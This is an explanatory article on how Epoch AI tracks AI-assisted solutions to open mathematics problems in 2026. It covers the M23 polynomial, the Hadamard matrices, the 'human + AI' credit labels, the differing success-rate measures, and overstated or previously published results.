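Epoch had rated the M23 problem a Major Advance. On 9 August, Huang and five other mathematicians posted a polynomial that solves it. Its largest coefficients have 14 digits, and the prompt required fewer than 100.

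Several people had come close before. Two constructions from the 1980s worked if the coefficients could involve √−23 or √−7. Louis Granboulan's 1996 construction worked over any number system in which a certain curve has a point, but that curve has no rational points. In 2013 Noam Elkies computed four polynomials whose coefficients lie in a larger number system than the rationals.

The standard technique, the rigidity method, starts from three conjugacy classes of the group. Two rearrangements belong to the same class if relabelling the objects by a member of the group turns one into the other. Mathematicians then count the ways to choose one element from each class so that the three multiply to the identity and generate the whole group, treating choices that differ only by such a relabelling as the same. Each choice leads to a polynomial containing a parameter *t*. If there is only one choice,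 the polynomial's coefficients can be made rational, because the algebraic symmetries that could otherwise swap that choice with another must leave it unchanged.

M23 has 17 classes, and the smallest count from any suitable choice of three is seven. Huang and colleagues used an existing algorithm to compute the seven corresponding curves numerically, then identified the exact numbers that the decimals approximated. They found that the symmetries left one of the seven curves fixed, which they call miraculous and for which they have no conceptual explanation. One might have expected the symmetries to mix all seven together, so that none could have rational coefficients.

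Setting *t* to different rational numbers gives infinitely many polynomials with the group M23, which is more than Epoch had asked for. The numerical steps were not rigorous, but the team checked the final polynomials exactly. The solution combined known methods with a lucky fact, so this Major Advance did not require new theory.

The team had started at a workshop on AI and number theory at the end of May, about ten weeks earlier. It used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies. The mathematicians wrote the paper themselves and ran the final checks without AI. Epoch's staff had guessed that one expert would need 3–12 months of full-time work, so ten weeks for six experts and their AI tools is not obviously faster than expected.

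### Twelve matrices in one post

The Hadamard problem was to find a grid of 1s and −1s of order 668, which had been the smallest unknown size for about twenty years. On 12 August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a solution on X, together with matrices for the other eleven unknown sizes below 2000. He described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude, according to Nechita. He did not explain in the post how they found the matrices.

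In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026), Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues verified all twelve and worked out their structure. The matrix of order 668 is made mostly of circulants, square blocks in which each row is the one above shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. It uses four circulants of size 166, arranged in a four-by-four pattern with a border four entries wide (4 × 166 + 4 = 668). A solver therefore has to find only four rows of 166 signs, or 664 signs, instead of 446,224 entries.

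If you shift all four rows by the same number of places and multiply each one entry by entry with its original, the products must add up to −4 in total, whatever the shift. For rows of length 2, (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, −1) work, because the only possible shift gives 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4. The result is a Hadamard matrix of order 12. For rows of length 166, the condition must hold for 165 shifts, and there are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose the signs.

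This design combines two older constructions, one with four circulants and no border and one with two circulants and a border. How the team found the signs remains unknown. At five of the other sizes, the rows are so regular that fewer than one in 10¹⁷ typical solutions would match them, so the team probably searched only rows of that kind. At 668, Egan and colleagues found no evidence of such a shortcut. Nobody can tell from the finished matrix whether a person or Claude had the main idea, or how much computing the search took.

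Other mathematicians built on the result even without an explanation. Cooley used rows of the same kind to find Hadamard matrices of orders 2092, 2292 and 2588. Egan and colleagues found matrices of sixteen more orders. The smallest order with no known Hadamard matrix is now 2396.

### Human, AI or both

Epoch AI had to decide whom to credit for M23 and for the Hadamard matrix within two days of each other. On 11 August, Epoch marked M23 as solved by humans, because it counted a problem as solved by AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. One M23 author had said that the boundaries between human and AI reasoning "are not clear". Another wrote that several key decisions had clearly come from the mathematicians' judgement.

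The next day, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although Alpöge had credited three people as well as Claude. Epoch promised to change the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

Epoch counted doubt about who had contributed what against AI for M23, but not for the Hadamard matrix. It relied heavily on the teams' own accounts, and the M23 team had said much more about its work. Relying on these accounts makes an AI label less likely when a team carefully describes its human contributions, and may result in one by default when a team says almost nothing.

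On 16 September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch said people had solved several problems by actively directing AI in an iterative process, and that these problems would probably have stayed unsolved without AI. Epoch soon provisionally credited the Hadamard solution this way. *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026) notes in its reference list that Epoch's page marked the problem in September as solved by a collaboration between AI and humans.

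The new label is more informative than either old one, but it depends on a judgement about what would have happened without AI. That judgement is difficult for M23. The algorithm for computing the curves already existed, and a team without AI might have tried the same three classes. But AI helped the authors rule out other approaches, which may be why they reached this one within ten weeks. Epoch AI says in its September entry that it updated several problems, but does not list them.

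It also suggests that anyone who needs a simple division between humans and AI should count "human + AI" as AI. By Epoch's account, collaborations counted as human before September. By He's tally, people working with AI solved five of the ten problems, so half of all the solutions would move from human to AI. The highest level AI has reached may also change, because AI has helped produce a Major Advance if M23 counts as a joint solution, while a purely human solution would be no evidence either way.

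### The count so far

Epoch AI reported three AI solutions among the 50 problems on 31 July. Removing the Littlewood-Richardson problem in September left 49, and He counted ten of them (about 20%) as solved. That count includes solutions by people as well as by AI.

The solved problems come from at least three of the four notability tiers. The elliptic curve problem was rated Moderately Interesting, the 2-adic Galois group problem a Solid Result and M23 a Major Advance. AI has not solved the problems strictly in order of notability. Many in the lower tiers are still unsolved, including the one about books in graph theory, while a team used known methods to solve the much more significant M23 problem.

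Epoch has also marked the problem about ζ(5) as solved, although the verifier never checked that proof.

### Other ways of counting

Success rates are much lower on FrontierMath Erdős, at 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% for the other four models. Adamczewski and Bloom write that Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. He had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

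OpenAI's October release gives a third figure, roughly 9%, if one divides the 372 problems with results by the 4,000 or so attempted. An attempt means something different in each case:

| | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attempt | Epoch runs each model four times per problem, but outsiders' attempts go uncounted | One run of up to $300 and 72 hours | Any problem OpenAI's model tried |
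| What counts as a success | An answer that the verifier accepts and a mathematician confirms | A Lean proof or disproof of a fixed statement | A result that OpenAI released |
| Result | 10 of 49, by anyone | 2 of 68 for the best model | 372 of about 4,000 |

These percentages can't be ranked because the first combines the work of everyone who has tried, the second measures one run by one model, and the third depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Of the three, only the Erdős benchmark gives every model the same test. Instead of internet access, each model has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

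The 68 conjectures cover only 65 separate problems. Three of the conjectures concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Each of the three proposes a different possible answer. Because disproofs count as well, anyone who proved the exact number would settle all three and gain more than 4 percentage points.

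The 3% also soon became a poor guide to AI's abilities. Epoch AI published the benchmark on 1 September, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's October release. Epoch could not have included OpenAI's model in its September test because the model was not public.

The model itself seems to have been considerably better, and more computing power was probably not the main reason for the improvement. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, though the hardest Erdős problems may have taken much longer.

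OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted. When it announced solutions to ten problems in the summer, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October figures largely answer that objection for the later release, but they count problems rather than runs, so a problem that took twenty tries could look the same as one that took one.

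### Successes that were not new

A success rate can also be too high if it includes solutions that were already published. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 of them (44%) turned out to be in earlier papers. In 2025, according to the same article, OpenAI said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when the answers were already in print. The mathematician who runs the list of problems called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

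Tao's tally is a reason to treat an announced solution as provisional until specialists have searched the literature. Cutting every later count by 44% would be a mistake, because those 32 solutions concern Erdős problems, many of which had received little attention. A polynomial for M23 is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in an old paper, since M23 was the last missing case of a well-known programme. The risk is greater for obscure problems, and Daniel Litt had warned that solutions to some of Epoch's problems might already be in the literature.

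Formal proofs also need human readers. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this problem by fixing each statement in advance and accepting only a proof or disproof of that exact statement. Epoch could still have mistranslated a problem into Lean, so Bloom reviewed the statements it had translated with AI.

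Outright errors seem to have been less common. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day because of a sign error. (The papers outnumber the 372 problems that Leech and colleagues count, presumably because some problems have more than one paper.) But a day is very little time to check 722 papers, so more errors may turn up.

### Results that no verifier could record

The most famous result of the year was Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and has passed six separate checkers, but Novaknown reports that nobody can yet explain why it works. The problem could not have appeared in Epoch's collection. Dan Romik had used it in July to illustrate the limits of Epoch's format, since a verifier could have checked only a disproof. Epoch had also ruled out asking for a disproof, because mathematicians generally believed the hypothesis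 was true.

In August, Claude had produced a partial result about the same zeros. Anthropic says it was an unintended byproduct of a request to solve the Riemann hypothesis itself. A fixed list of problems leaves out discoveries like this, even important ones, because nobody knew to ask for them.

Another example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal model proved the equations to be "fatally flawed", making this the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. The result is in one sense a counterexample, because a single flow for which the equations break down is enough to settle the problem. But it needs a proof, because a simulation only approximates the flow and can't show that the breakdown really happens.

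Some new algorithms would also be hard to record. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses a paper from an unnamed American company, apparently OpenAI. That paper describes a way to multiply two *n*-digit binary numbers in a number of steps proportional to *n*(log *n*)^(1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The best previous bound was proportional to *n* log *n*, which mathematicians widely believed was optimal.

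Harvey had not checked most of the details but thought the new bound was plausible. Epoch's factoring verifier detects a new method by timing it. A similar test would probably not detect this improvement, because the saving grows so slowly that it may only become noticeable for numbers too large for any computer to store.

Harvey concludes that an automated system can now solve hard problems "far better than any human". Epoch's count of ten solved problems out of 49 could not support that conclusion. The count includes only the kinds of answer that its problems ask for and depends on which problems people have tried, so it could be modest even if progress elsewhere were very rapid.

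### The board's forecasts

In July, Romik expected AI to prove at least one dramatic new result within a year, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis results both came within about four months. But he also expected AI's breakthroughs over that year to be fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects.

The summer's results fitted this second part well. On 19 July, shortly before Epoch published his commentary, Alpöge announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when one can reverse a system of polynomial formulas. The answer was a counterexample, which other mathematicians had verified by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The Hadamard matrices and the elliptic curve in August were rare objects of the kind he described.

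The general proofs in OpenAI's October release then contradicted the forecast, and the Riemann proof did so even more clearly. It establishes a general theorem, and its Lean code has more than fourteen times as many lines as the code for the unit distance result, although the line count does not show how long the proof would be in prose.

Bloom was more accurate about credit. In his July commentary for Epoch AI, he predicted that some solutions would come from researchers working with AI rather than from AI alone. This happened within two weeks, and Epoch had to create a label for such solutions.

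Bloom had also predicted that solutions would come in batches, and Litt had predicted a run of solutions to mostly easier problems. Both expected quiet periods to follow. The first part of each prediction looks right so far, since the number of solved problems rose quickly between July and the autumn. Epoch did not rate M23 among the easier problems, but Litt had allowed for a few harder ones. It is too early to tell whether a lull will follow, especially as Litt was thinking of months and years.

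Bloom mainly hoped that some of the problems would force AI to invent new techniques. M23 did not, and the Hadamard team has not explained its method. The Riemann proof may contain new techniques, but mathematicians will have to understand it before they can tell.
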